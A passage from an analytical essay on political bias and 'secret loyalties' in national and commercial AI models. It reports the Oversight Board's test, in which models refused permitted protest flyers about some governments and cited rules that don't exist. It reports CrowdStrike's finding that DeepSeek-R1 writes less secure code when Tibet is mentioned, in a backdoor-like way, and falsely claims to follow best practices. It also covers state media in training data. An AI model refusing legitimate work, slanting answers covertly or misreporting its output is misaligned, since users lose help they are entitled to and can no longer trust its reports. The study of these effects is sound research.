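Kazakhstan has a stronger linguistic case than Russia for a national assistant, since much less text exists in Kazakh than in Russian. In December 2024, researchers at the state-founded Nazarbayev University released KazLLM, a model built on Meta's Llama. The country's AI law, *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), begins by defining a "data library" suitable for training models and the person who assembles one. A shared library of Kazakh text would help any developer, including the government's critics,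 as long as nobody removes the critics' writing from it.

In the Gulf, language and politics are harder to separate. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, makes the open-weight Falcon models. A 2021 cybercrime law in the United Arab Emirates makes it an offense to damage the reputation of the state or its institutions online, so developers there have reason to be cautious even without a rule on chatbots. In Saudi Arabia, a state data authority developed the Arabic model ALLaM. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched a chatbot based on ALLaM in 2025 and promoted it as reflecting Islamic values. Users can expect those values to shape its answers on religion, but they wouldn't learn from the promotion that it might also omit information about the royal family.

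The comparison by Noels and colleagues included no model from India, Kazakhstan or the Gulf, so it can't show whether any of these products protects its own government. The petition experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests testing this by giving a national model the same request about its own country and about others. A model built to serve a local language should give more detail about its own country and describe a corrupt minister there as plainly as one elsewhere. If it is vague only about its own country's ministers, it probably has a political bias, whether or not its makers intended one.

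### Does everyone know whose model it is?

The argument works best for a Russian citizen using GigaChat, who knows that Sber is a state bank and has years of practice discounting state television. But television news is nearly all politics, while people mostly ask an assistant about recipes, homework and train times. There is usually no reason to slant those answers, so users learn to trust the assistant, and nothing warns them when an answer is slanted. Ownership is also a poor guide to particular answers. A citizen who assumed that Sber's products always favor the government would have wrongly expected Kandinsky to draw the "liberation" pictures. And knowing who owns Yandex doesn't help a user tell whether Alice really has no information about a novel or is withholding it.

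Alice won't discuss the war in English, but it takes the Kremlin's side in Russian. A foreigner who tries it only in English will probably notice the refusals and is likely to conclude that a Russian company is avoiding a dangerous subject. Knowing who owns Alice helps this user explain the refusals but doesn't reveal the propaganda. A Russian speaker in Kazakhstan or Germany may well see the propaganda, but with less experience of Russian media than someone in Russia would have to judge it by.

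The argument doesn't hold at all for customers of a company that has built on the model without disclosing it. This could become common, because Sber wants to sell its technology to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to develop their own. The Atlantic Council notes that Russia's law doesn't specify whether such a buyer would get a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia, or who would control the updates and content filters. The buyer might also add its own political filtering.

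If a health ministry in another country put its own name on an assistant based on GigaChat, citizens would know that the ministry runs it but have no reason to suspect Russian influence. If the assistant blamed Ukraine for the war, they would take this as their own government's view or as fact. China requires an app to display the name of the filed model it uses. A similar label would tell citizens where the model came from, but not which answers its origin had affected.

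## Behavior that no government ordered

In a test for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer criticizing King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. The requests came from Australia, and Meta is an American company. The refusals served the king's interests, but nothing suggests that Cambodia had asked Meta to protect him.

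Whether this is a secret loyalty depends on the word "intentionally" in the definition. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* omits that word and requires only that the model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. That wording would make Llama secretly loyal to the King of Cambodia, which is absurd. The definition therefore seems to need "intentionally", but applying it requires finding out why a model behaves as it does.

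### Four possible causes

The simplest cause is a government order. Pan and Xu quote a rare public example, the Chinese internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the software company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

A company may also guess what the state wants. In October 2023, shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell by nearly 10 percent after its Spark 3.0 model called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant", according to *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025). A competitor that saw this would have reason to make its own model careful about Mao, even without an order from a regulator.

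The other two causes don't require anyone to want the behavior. A model can absorb a government's views from its training text, and training it for one purpose can change how it behaves in other situations. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, though presumably no official wanted it to. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription that praises Mao.

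| Cause | Who intends the behavior | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The government, and the company that obeys | A document, or a sudden change after an official demand |
| Guess | The company | Internal rules, or large differences between companies under the same law |
| Slanted training text | Nobody at the developer | The same slant in models from several countries, varying with the language of the question |
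| Side effect of other training | Nobody | Odd behavior in unrelated tasks, often of no use to the state |

Several causes can operate at once, and a single answer rarely shows which ones did.

### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in this research. The Board accessed the models from an internet address in Australia through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which ran them mainly in the United States. It switched off the services' extra content filters, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

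The requests, all in English, concerned ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made seven kinds of request about each target, repeated each request five times per model, and collected 13,524 answers.

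Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34 percent of these requests when they concerned the restrictive places and 14 percent when they concerned the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert 2026) reports that the figure for China alone was 45 percent. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The estimate is rough because it compares only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27.

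The averages hide large differences between models. (The Board labels models by generation, so its "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5 and its "DeepSeek-V3" is version 3.2.)

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
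| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The gap didn't extend to the other requests. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models declined 41 percent of the time for both groups. For both groups, they also refused more than 90 percent of requests to justify or joke about violence against the authorities.

Some refusals cited the law of the country concerned. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which are laws against insulting a monarch. DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer against the Saudi government could break Saudi law. These answers resemble the one from the imaginary assistant that names a press law, but Thai and Saudi law don't stop someone in Australia from making a flyer there.

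Other refusals cited rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and once explained that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all five against Trump, but when the subject was the Saudi crown prince, it told the Board that it couldn't criticize heads of state.

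The Board cautions that a model's stated reason is not a reliable explanation of its behavior. Gemini's mention of lèse-majesté doesn't show that Google programmed Thai law into it. Its training data may have included so many reports of Thai prosecutions that it treats criticism of the king as a crime to avoid.

### What could explain the gap

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. The possible causes it lists are biases in the training data, the effects of later training, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. However, its results make some explanations less likely.

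Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, and Google would presumably have applied any agreement to protect foreign monarchs to both of its models. The local laws don't predict the refusals very well either. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although the Board chose Turkey because the country enforces its speech laws. Taiwan strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. These results fit a general wariness of subjects that look dangerous or disputed better than they fit obedience to particular laws.

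Concern for the user could be one reason for this result, as it could be for the American models' caution about petitions in China. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that someone there would hand out the flyer. The Board found that models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Of the 232 answers that gave this advice, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of 145 similar answers about permissive places. The Board worries that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against the Chinese or Saudi government would get less help. That may be right, but the Board tested only protests held in the country being criticized.

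DeepSeek's opinions are harder to attribute to caution. Its V3 model sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its clear answers about them, and its R1 model did so in 84 percent of its 56 clear answers. R1 sided with the Turkish authorities in only 2 percent of its answers, so it doesn't defend every restrictive government. Because DeepSeek also has to comply with Article 4, its opinions are much more plausibly intentional than Llama's refusals about Cambodia.

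Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Calvert contrasts the Board's uncertainty with a policy statement proposed in the same month by the US Federal Trade Commission, which starts from the worry that companies secretly distort answers for ideological ends. The Board tested only what the models produced, so its data would fit either account.

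### Insecure code for Tibet

Side effects can be more harmful than a missing flyer. The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an experiment on the full open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second model graded the code's security and agreed with a human expert on 91 percent of a sample.

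R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the instructions had no added description, and 27.2 percent of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, although the programming tasks were the same.

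In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code and handled customers' data insecurely, then told the user it had followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, R1 wrote a secure version.

This looks a lot like a backdoor. A word that has nothing to do with the task sets off a harmful change, the user gets no warning, and the people affected are ones whom the Chinese state might want to spy on. But R1 also writes insecure code when nobody mentions Tibet, so the word only makes a common fault more frequent. A spy agency would presumably prefer a specific weakness that it knew how to exploit. R1's faults varied, and the payment software wasn't even valid code in the language requested. (An attacker who wanted to be able to deny everything might accept such unreliable results, so this argument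 isn't conclusive.)

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior in unrelated tasks. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that association may have made its work worse in general. If so, R1 should also write worse code for other groups it associates with something bad. One of CrowdStrike's descriptions, "run by the Islamic State", would be a good test of this, but the company published no separate result for it.

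In the same experiment, R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. DeepSeek probably trained the model to refuse when this subject came up, even if it never intended the insecure code.

### Answers about the wrong country

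Political training can also affect answers about countries that Chinese censors have little reason to protect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to such statements in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter.

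The subject mattered more than the country. Questions about political opposition or minority rights prompted the change whether the country was friendly to China or not, while questions about food and geography didn't, except for Taiwan. (Qwen's answer about Taiwanese cuisine began by declaring the island an inalienable part of China.)

CEIAS attributes the pattern to Chinese rules that make developers train models to recognize sensitive topics. But the rules don't require a lecture about China in reply to a question about Australia, and such an answer is useless to the customer. The developers probably trained the models on sensitive questions about China, and the models learned to respond to the subject regardless of the country. The test can't show whether this explanation is right, because an AI model did the scoring, each question ran only once per language, and OpenRouter, the service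 that CEIAS used, passes requests to hosts that may add their own instructions.

### State media in the training text

Comparing a model's answers in different languages can only hint that a slant comes from the training text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages that closely matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

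The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 further training on text from state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions asked in Chinese about China's politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers nearly 80 percent of the time. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. This is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but training on this text all at once at the end probably has more effect than scattering the same text through a huge collection.

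Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues also found that where the press was less free, commercial models praised the government more in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the researchers attribute it to how models are trained and don't suspect direct manipulation, but fear that states could exploit the effect in future.

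*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount of state media in FineWeb, another open collection. Of the English pages from state-owned or state-funded outlets, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters asked web crawlers not to collect their pages, while controlled outlets mostly remained available. The broadcasters surely didn't intend to increase the share of propaganda.

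The 93 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because state media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 percent in 2013. The controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. The 93 percent also includes the US government's Voice of America, which is now classified as controlled.

The shares are much larger for smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets, which therefore produced about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. State media supplied 5.3 percent of the Kazakh pages, about two thirds of them from controlled outlets. A developer who only wants a model that can write Uyghur will find it hard to avoid government text.

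State media can also influence a model's answers without any training. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the largest effect.

Training text should affect Chinese models more when users write in Chinese. CEIAS found this on the ten most affected topics, where heavy insertion of official rhetoric rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Chinese. In Ko's test, DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan followed the opposite pattern, but Ko concedes that the answers can't show whether anyone intended it.

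### Slant inherited by derived models

Like Yandex, some Japanese companies have built on Chinese parameters. Ito and Takaguchi identified 19 models that these companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They put 300 questions to four of these models, all based on Qwen, and to 17 Chinese and four Western models. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the official safety requirements.

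The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese models on 11.7 percent and the Western models on 5.8 percent. The Japanese average is misleading because two of the four models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 and 35.7 percent of the questions. One of the latter two answered a question about Taiwan's democracy movement by calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". The other condemned the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent.

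These percentages are a rough guide to political slant. Some of the questions asked for help with spreading false information, which many models would refuse for ordinary safety reasons. Llama 2 13B, a Western model, refused 21.3 percent of them. The method also counted only set phrases such as "I cannot answer" as refusals, so a fluent answer that repeated Beijing's position could score zero. Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers too, and confirmed that two of the Japanese models had lost much of the slant. They couldn't explain why those two had, since all four had received further training on Japanese text. They asked every question in Chinese, so the test doesn't show what a Japanese customer writing in Japanese would see.

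A model can also pick up behavior by training on another model's answers. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's output. Its code showed much the same bias as R1's, often more strongly.

The intention condition is awkward to apply to derived models. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen to satisfy Chinese rules and so intended the slant, but the Japanese companies had no evident reason to want it. If the definition requires only that someone intentionally caused the behavior, the inherited slant meets it. The company selling the model may be unable to disclose the slant because it doesn't know about it, and its customers have little reason to suspect it. Some of the 19 models even appeared as "domestic base models" in projects organized by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency.

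### When a known slant stays in place

A developer that didn't know about a slant in its model can learn of it later. DeepSeek has been able to read about the insecure code since November 2025, and all six companies in the Oversight Board's test have had access to its results since July 2026. The Board wants developers to look for such accidental restrictions and remove them. If a company knows about a slant and releases the next model with it unchanged, the slant may seem to be company policy now.

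Developers can sometimes reduce the state propaganda in their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language web pages by topic for this purpose. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as the war and gay rights, so the text that remains online doesn't show what Russians would freely say. A developer who now leaves the same pages in can't claim that nobody knew about the problem or how to approach it.

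A company can know about a slant in its model without wanting it, though. Every model has known faults, and companies can't fix all of them before each release. Removing the controlled outlets from the Uyghur text would shrink an already small supply by about a tenth. Filtering also requires someone to decide which views are propaganda, and a government can use the same technique to remove criticism of itself, much as China's limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content in training sources does.

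The developer's reason for leaving the slant in place matters most. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* relays xAI's explanation that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views because it could identify its developer. If xAI had then kept this behavior because Musk liked it, the accident would have become a loyalty, whereas keeping it for a month because the engineers were busy would have been negligence.

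Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives by comparing the problems it fixes with those it leaves. Suppose a developer learns that its model won't criticize two foreign governments. It fixes the problem for the country where it has no customers but not for the country where it is applying for a license. If both fixes were equally easy, the difference would be good evidence that the developer chose to leave the second problem in place. To detect such differences, researchers would have to repeat tests like the Board's on each new version of the models.

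## One model, different rules in different countries

The Oversight Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so it would have missed any stricter rules that one of the ten models applied only to users in Turkey. Online services often behave differently by country, usually because local law requires it, and AI companies are starting to do the same.

### How a service varies its behavior

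The service first has to work out where the user is, usually from the IP address, a number that identifies the user's connection and that databases match to a rough location. According to OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, the company estimates a device's general area from information such as its IP address, partly for security reasons. Users can easily get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server somewhere else. A user in Istanbul can then appear to be in Amsterdam.

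Once the software has identified the user's country, it can add a paragraph to the system prompt, turn on an extra output filter or pass the request to a different model. The model doesn't need any information about the country, and the company can change the rule within hours.

A company can also sell a separate version in one country, as Apple and Samsung do with the AI features on their phones in mainland China. A VPN wouldn't get around restrictions built into the phone. A company can fine-tune a separate copy of its model for a single large customer.

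With open-weight models, the rules depend on who runs the model, since the filters in the maker's own app don't come with the download.

Even without a written rule about countries, a model's answers can depend on clues in the prompt, such as the city named in a petition request to Kimi or the language of a question to Alice about the war in Ukraine.

### The logical form of a backdoor

All of these behaviors have the form "if condition C holds, do B", and so does a backdoor.

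| Case | Condition C | Behavior B | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | The prompt contains a secret phrase | The model writes insecure code | Nothing |
| Google in Germany | The search comes from a German address | Google leaves out pages that deny the Holocaust | A notice says that results are missing |
| DeepSeek | The user is on the official app | A filter deletes some answers | The answer disappears without a reason |
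| Alice | A question about the war is in Russian | The assistant endorses the Kremlin's claims | Nothing |

Conditional behavior, harm and a rare trigger don't by themselves distinguish a backdoor from a rule that a country's law requires. Almost everything a chatbot does is conditional. For example, it refuses if someone asks how to make nerve gas, and it answers in French if someone writes in French. Some developers plant harmless backdoors as fingerprints so that they can prove a stolen model is theirs, while a published law can do plenty of harm. Rarity seems more promising because an attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit, but testers in California are also unlikely to hit the condition "the user is in Turkey", which nobody chose for that reason.

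The most important question seems to be whether the people affected can find out about the behavior and what triggers it. One test is whether the behavior would still work if everyone knew about it. An attacker's trigger phrase is useless once it is public, because engineers will search for it and remove it, while a ban on Holocaust denial works just as well when everyone has read it. A chatbot that quietly favors a ruling family is closer to the attacker's trigger phrase, since users who knew about the bias would discount its answers.

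If ordinary software looks up the country and applies a rule, an auditor with access can read the list of rules. But if the condition is in the model's parameters, even the developer can't print it out, so the auditor has to find it by trial and error.

### Blocking by country before chatbots

In Germany, publicly denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law exempts teaching, research and reporting, so a chatbot there can still explain what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong. Courts apply the law in public, and it doesn't shield any officeholder or party from criticism, so it would be hard to name a principal whose interests it serves.

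Search engines and social networks have worked with laws like this for more than twenty years. Google removes illegal pages from its results in the countries where they are illegal, puts a notice at the bottom of the results page and sends copies of many removal requests to Lumen, a public archive. Twitter, now X, introduced blocking by country in 2012 and first used it against a neo-Nazi group in Germany. Readers there saw a notice that Twitter had withheld the account, while everyone elsewhere could still read it. Both companies also began publishing how many removal requests each government sent.

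A company can keep some of these habits even when the request is openly political. In August 2026 an Istanbul court ordered X to block the presidential campaign account of Ekrem Imamoglu, the city's jailed mayor. X blocked the account in Turkey but posted a copy of the order and challenged it in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026).

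All of this depends on the blocked material already existing. A court can identify a post by its address, the company can hide it, and outsiders can count how many posts it has hidden. A chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so a court that wants to control its answers has to describe a subject in general terms, and the company has to decide which answers that description covers.

### Grok in Turkey

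Grok publishes replies as posts on X and also answers users privately, so it falls between a social network and a chatbot. On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of its posts. A Turkish law professor cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) put the number at about 50. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* attributes the episode to a temporary loosening of Grok's filters on political topics. X removed some of the posts and hid others only in Turkey.

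The order covered existing posts and did not restrict what Grok could write next. xAI announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech", which would affect users everywhere, but the Turkish ruling may not have been the reason, because Grok had also been praising Adolf Hitler around that time. When Global Voices asked Grok about the ruling, Grok replied that it was still available to Turkish users, "just with a bit more caution". A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence, as the lists drawn from Chinese models showed. Someone could test whether Grok behaves differently in Turkey by asking it the same questions privately from Turkish and foreign IP addresses, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

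Turkish courts seem to have blocked Grok posts before the July order, which Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) described as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Expression Interrupted found 12 Grok posts that courts had blocked in four cases, starting in February 2025. The count apparently leaves out the 50 posts from July. The 12 posts concerned allegations against politicians, officials and public institutions, such as favoritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas. Some of the allegations may be true, and voters have an obvious interest in them. It is also much clearer than in the German case who benefits from the blocking.

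In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered X to block Grok's entire account. X still hadn't done so by August 2026, and the block would not have stopped the chatbot built into X from working. The public learned of the order from EngelliWeb, a project that tracks Turkish internet bans. The name of the court was unknown at first, according to IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. A year later Turkey blocked EngelliWeb's X account, according to Bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor’s X account* (2026).

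According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, the Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that stopping an AI system from answering questions on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. Such an order would suppress statements before anyone had made them. The publicly known Turkish orders against Grok haven't gone that far.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made unusually specific promises about such restrictions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026), which explains how the company adapts its models to particular countries. If ChatGPT omits content because of a legal requirement, it is supposed to indicate this in each response, stating what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. It is also supposed to identify any information added. Adapting the model to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or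 balance of facts presented".

ChatGPT would then have to add something like "I have left out some names because the Press Act prohibits reporting on them" when a user asks about the nine closed newspapers. The user would know that the list of four newspapers was incomplete, but still wouldn't get the missing names.

The promise about balance is hard to keep alongside the others. If a law forbids mentioning allegations against a king and ChatGPT complies, the remaining facts will mostly favor him, and a notice doesn't restore the balance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an exemption for such cases. In the consumer products, localization must not override the binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February text omits those words. The exemption appears among what OpenAI calls its red-line principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi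 Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 edition with the previous one and found these principles unchanged, so the exemption presumably still applies.

OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT will recognize an omission. A filter that deletes a sentence can easily put a notice in its place, but a model trained to avoid a subject may never write the sentence, so nothing triggers the notice. If OpenAI means to keep its promise, it has good reason to put legal restrictions in filters or standing instructions rather than in fine-tuning.

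OpenAI's promise of a notice covers omissions that the law requires, so it wouldn't clearly apply if an official merely asked OpenAI to leave something out. It also covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The Model Spec encourages developers who build on OpenAI's models, and organizations that buy ChatGPT for their members, to be equally open, but doesn't require it. OpenAI's own example of localization, a pilot for students in Estonia, may fall outside the promise because it is part of ChatGPT Edu, which educational institutions buy for their students.

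Some rules apply to every deployment. OpenAI prohibits anyone from using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It is unclear whether a chatbot that mildly favors a government would count as manipulation.

No public example of the promised notice seems to have appeared in the ten months since. Either OpenAI has had little to omit or it isn't marking what it omits. To find out which, researchers would have to test ChatGPT from inside countries with strict speech laws and compare the answers with those from elsewhere.

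### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. OpenAI's partner is G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

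One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content.

If OpenAI did agree, the notices and the political line would appear in different products. A civil servant in Abu Dhabi could ask ChatGPT at home about a jailed dissident and get an incomplete answer with a legal notice. The same question at work might produce the official account with no notice. OpenAI points out in the Model Spec that users can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience, but that only helps someone who already distrusts the version at work.

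Officials may well expect a government tool to take the government's side. The problem would be worse if the tuned version reached the public, and OpenAI (2025) had offered the year before to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" of partner countries. If OpenAI deliberately trained a version to favor the monarchy and didn't tell users, the version's loyalty would be secret from them, even though OpenAI, G42 and the government knew about it.

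The relationship has grown since February. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Under one, OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Another covers a government system that checks permit applications, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.

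It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI finished the version Albergotti described, or whether any of these customers will get it. An assistant for history lessons is more likely to have a political line than a system for checking food imports. If schools buy the assistant as organizations, OpenAI's promise of notices wouldn't bind them. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) notes that OpenAI was looking for Middle Eastern investors at the time. That gives the company a motive to please the UAE but isn't evidence that it made political concessions.

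### Does local compliance confine censorship or invite it?

The case for complying country by country is that the alternatives are often worse. A company that refuses may lose the whole market, and its users there may lose the service. When Wikipedia declined to remove pages in 2017, Turkey blocked the entire site for nearly three years. A company that removes material worldwide lets a single court decide what everyone can read. X blocked the Imamoglu account only in Turkey, so people in Berlin can still read it, and so can people in Istanbul with a VPN.

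The opposing argument is that blocking by country makes censorship easy to request. Hiding one journalist's account would anger far fewer people than shutting down all of X, which would anger millions and make headlines abroad, and the government can hide another account the next day. Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months, including those of journalists and LGBTI+ groups, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). In October, 21 human rights organizations urged X and other platforms to resist Turkey's orders, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

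The Turkish figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Turkey also blocks huge numbers of websites through internet providers, which requires no help from the sites, so it may be censoring more online content of every kind. A better test would compare how many orders a government sends to companies that comply and to companies that refuse. Wikipedia's experience suggests that refusal can work, since Turkey's Constitutional Court eventually overturned the ban. But most companies would find it harder to wait three years than Wikipedia did, because it is run by a charity that sells no advertising.

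Albergotti expects governments to find chatbots harder to control than social media, because people will be able to run open-weight models on their own phones. That will probably make filters harder to impose, but a downloaded model can still carry the slant of the government where it was developed, as DeepSeek and Qwen do. With hosted chatbots, complying with one demand seems more likely to invite others than it does on social media. A court order against a post covers only that post, but a request for a friendlier tone has no clear limit, and outsiders can't track its effects by counting hidden posts. A company that has tuned a chatbot to one government's politics also can't tell the next government that doing so is technically impossible.

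## Purchase conditions: what governments require of the models they buy

If OpenAI did tune a version of ChatGPT to the UAE monarchy's politics, it did so for a customer, and no law was involved. Governments buy a lot of AI, and they can ask suppliers for behavior that would be hard to impose by law.

An agency puts a requirement in its call for bids, and the winning company promises to meet it. If the model falls short, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. The company usually decides how to comply, and it can also turn down the work. According to the National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), Google declined in 2018 to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees objected. A purchase condition therefore doesn't strictly compel behavior, although losing a government customer can be very expensive.

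### The federal order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

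Because of that exception, the neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule. The order also instructs the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A model could pass with an openly stated slant but fail if the same slant were hidden. This is close to the distinction between an overt and a secret loyalty, and it depends on the same word, "intentionally".

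The administration's reason is that Americans will increasingly learn from AI, and that ideology built into a model makes its answers less accurate. The order gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a factual error that any buyer might object to, but the third is a dispute about values. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

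### What vendors must disclose

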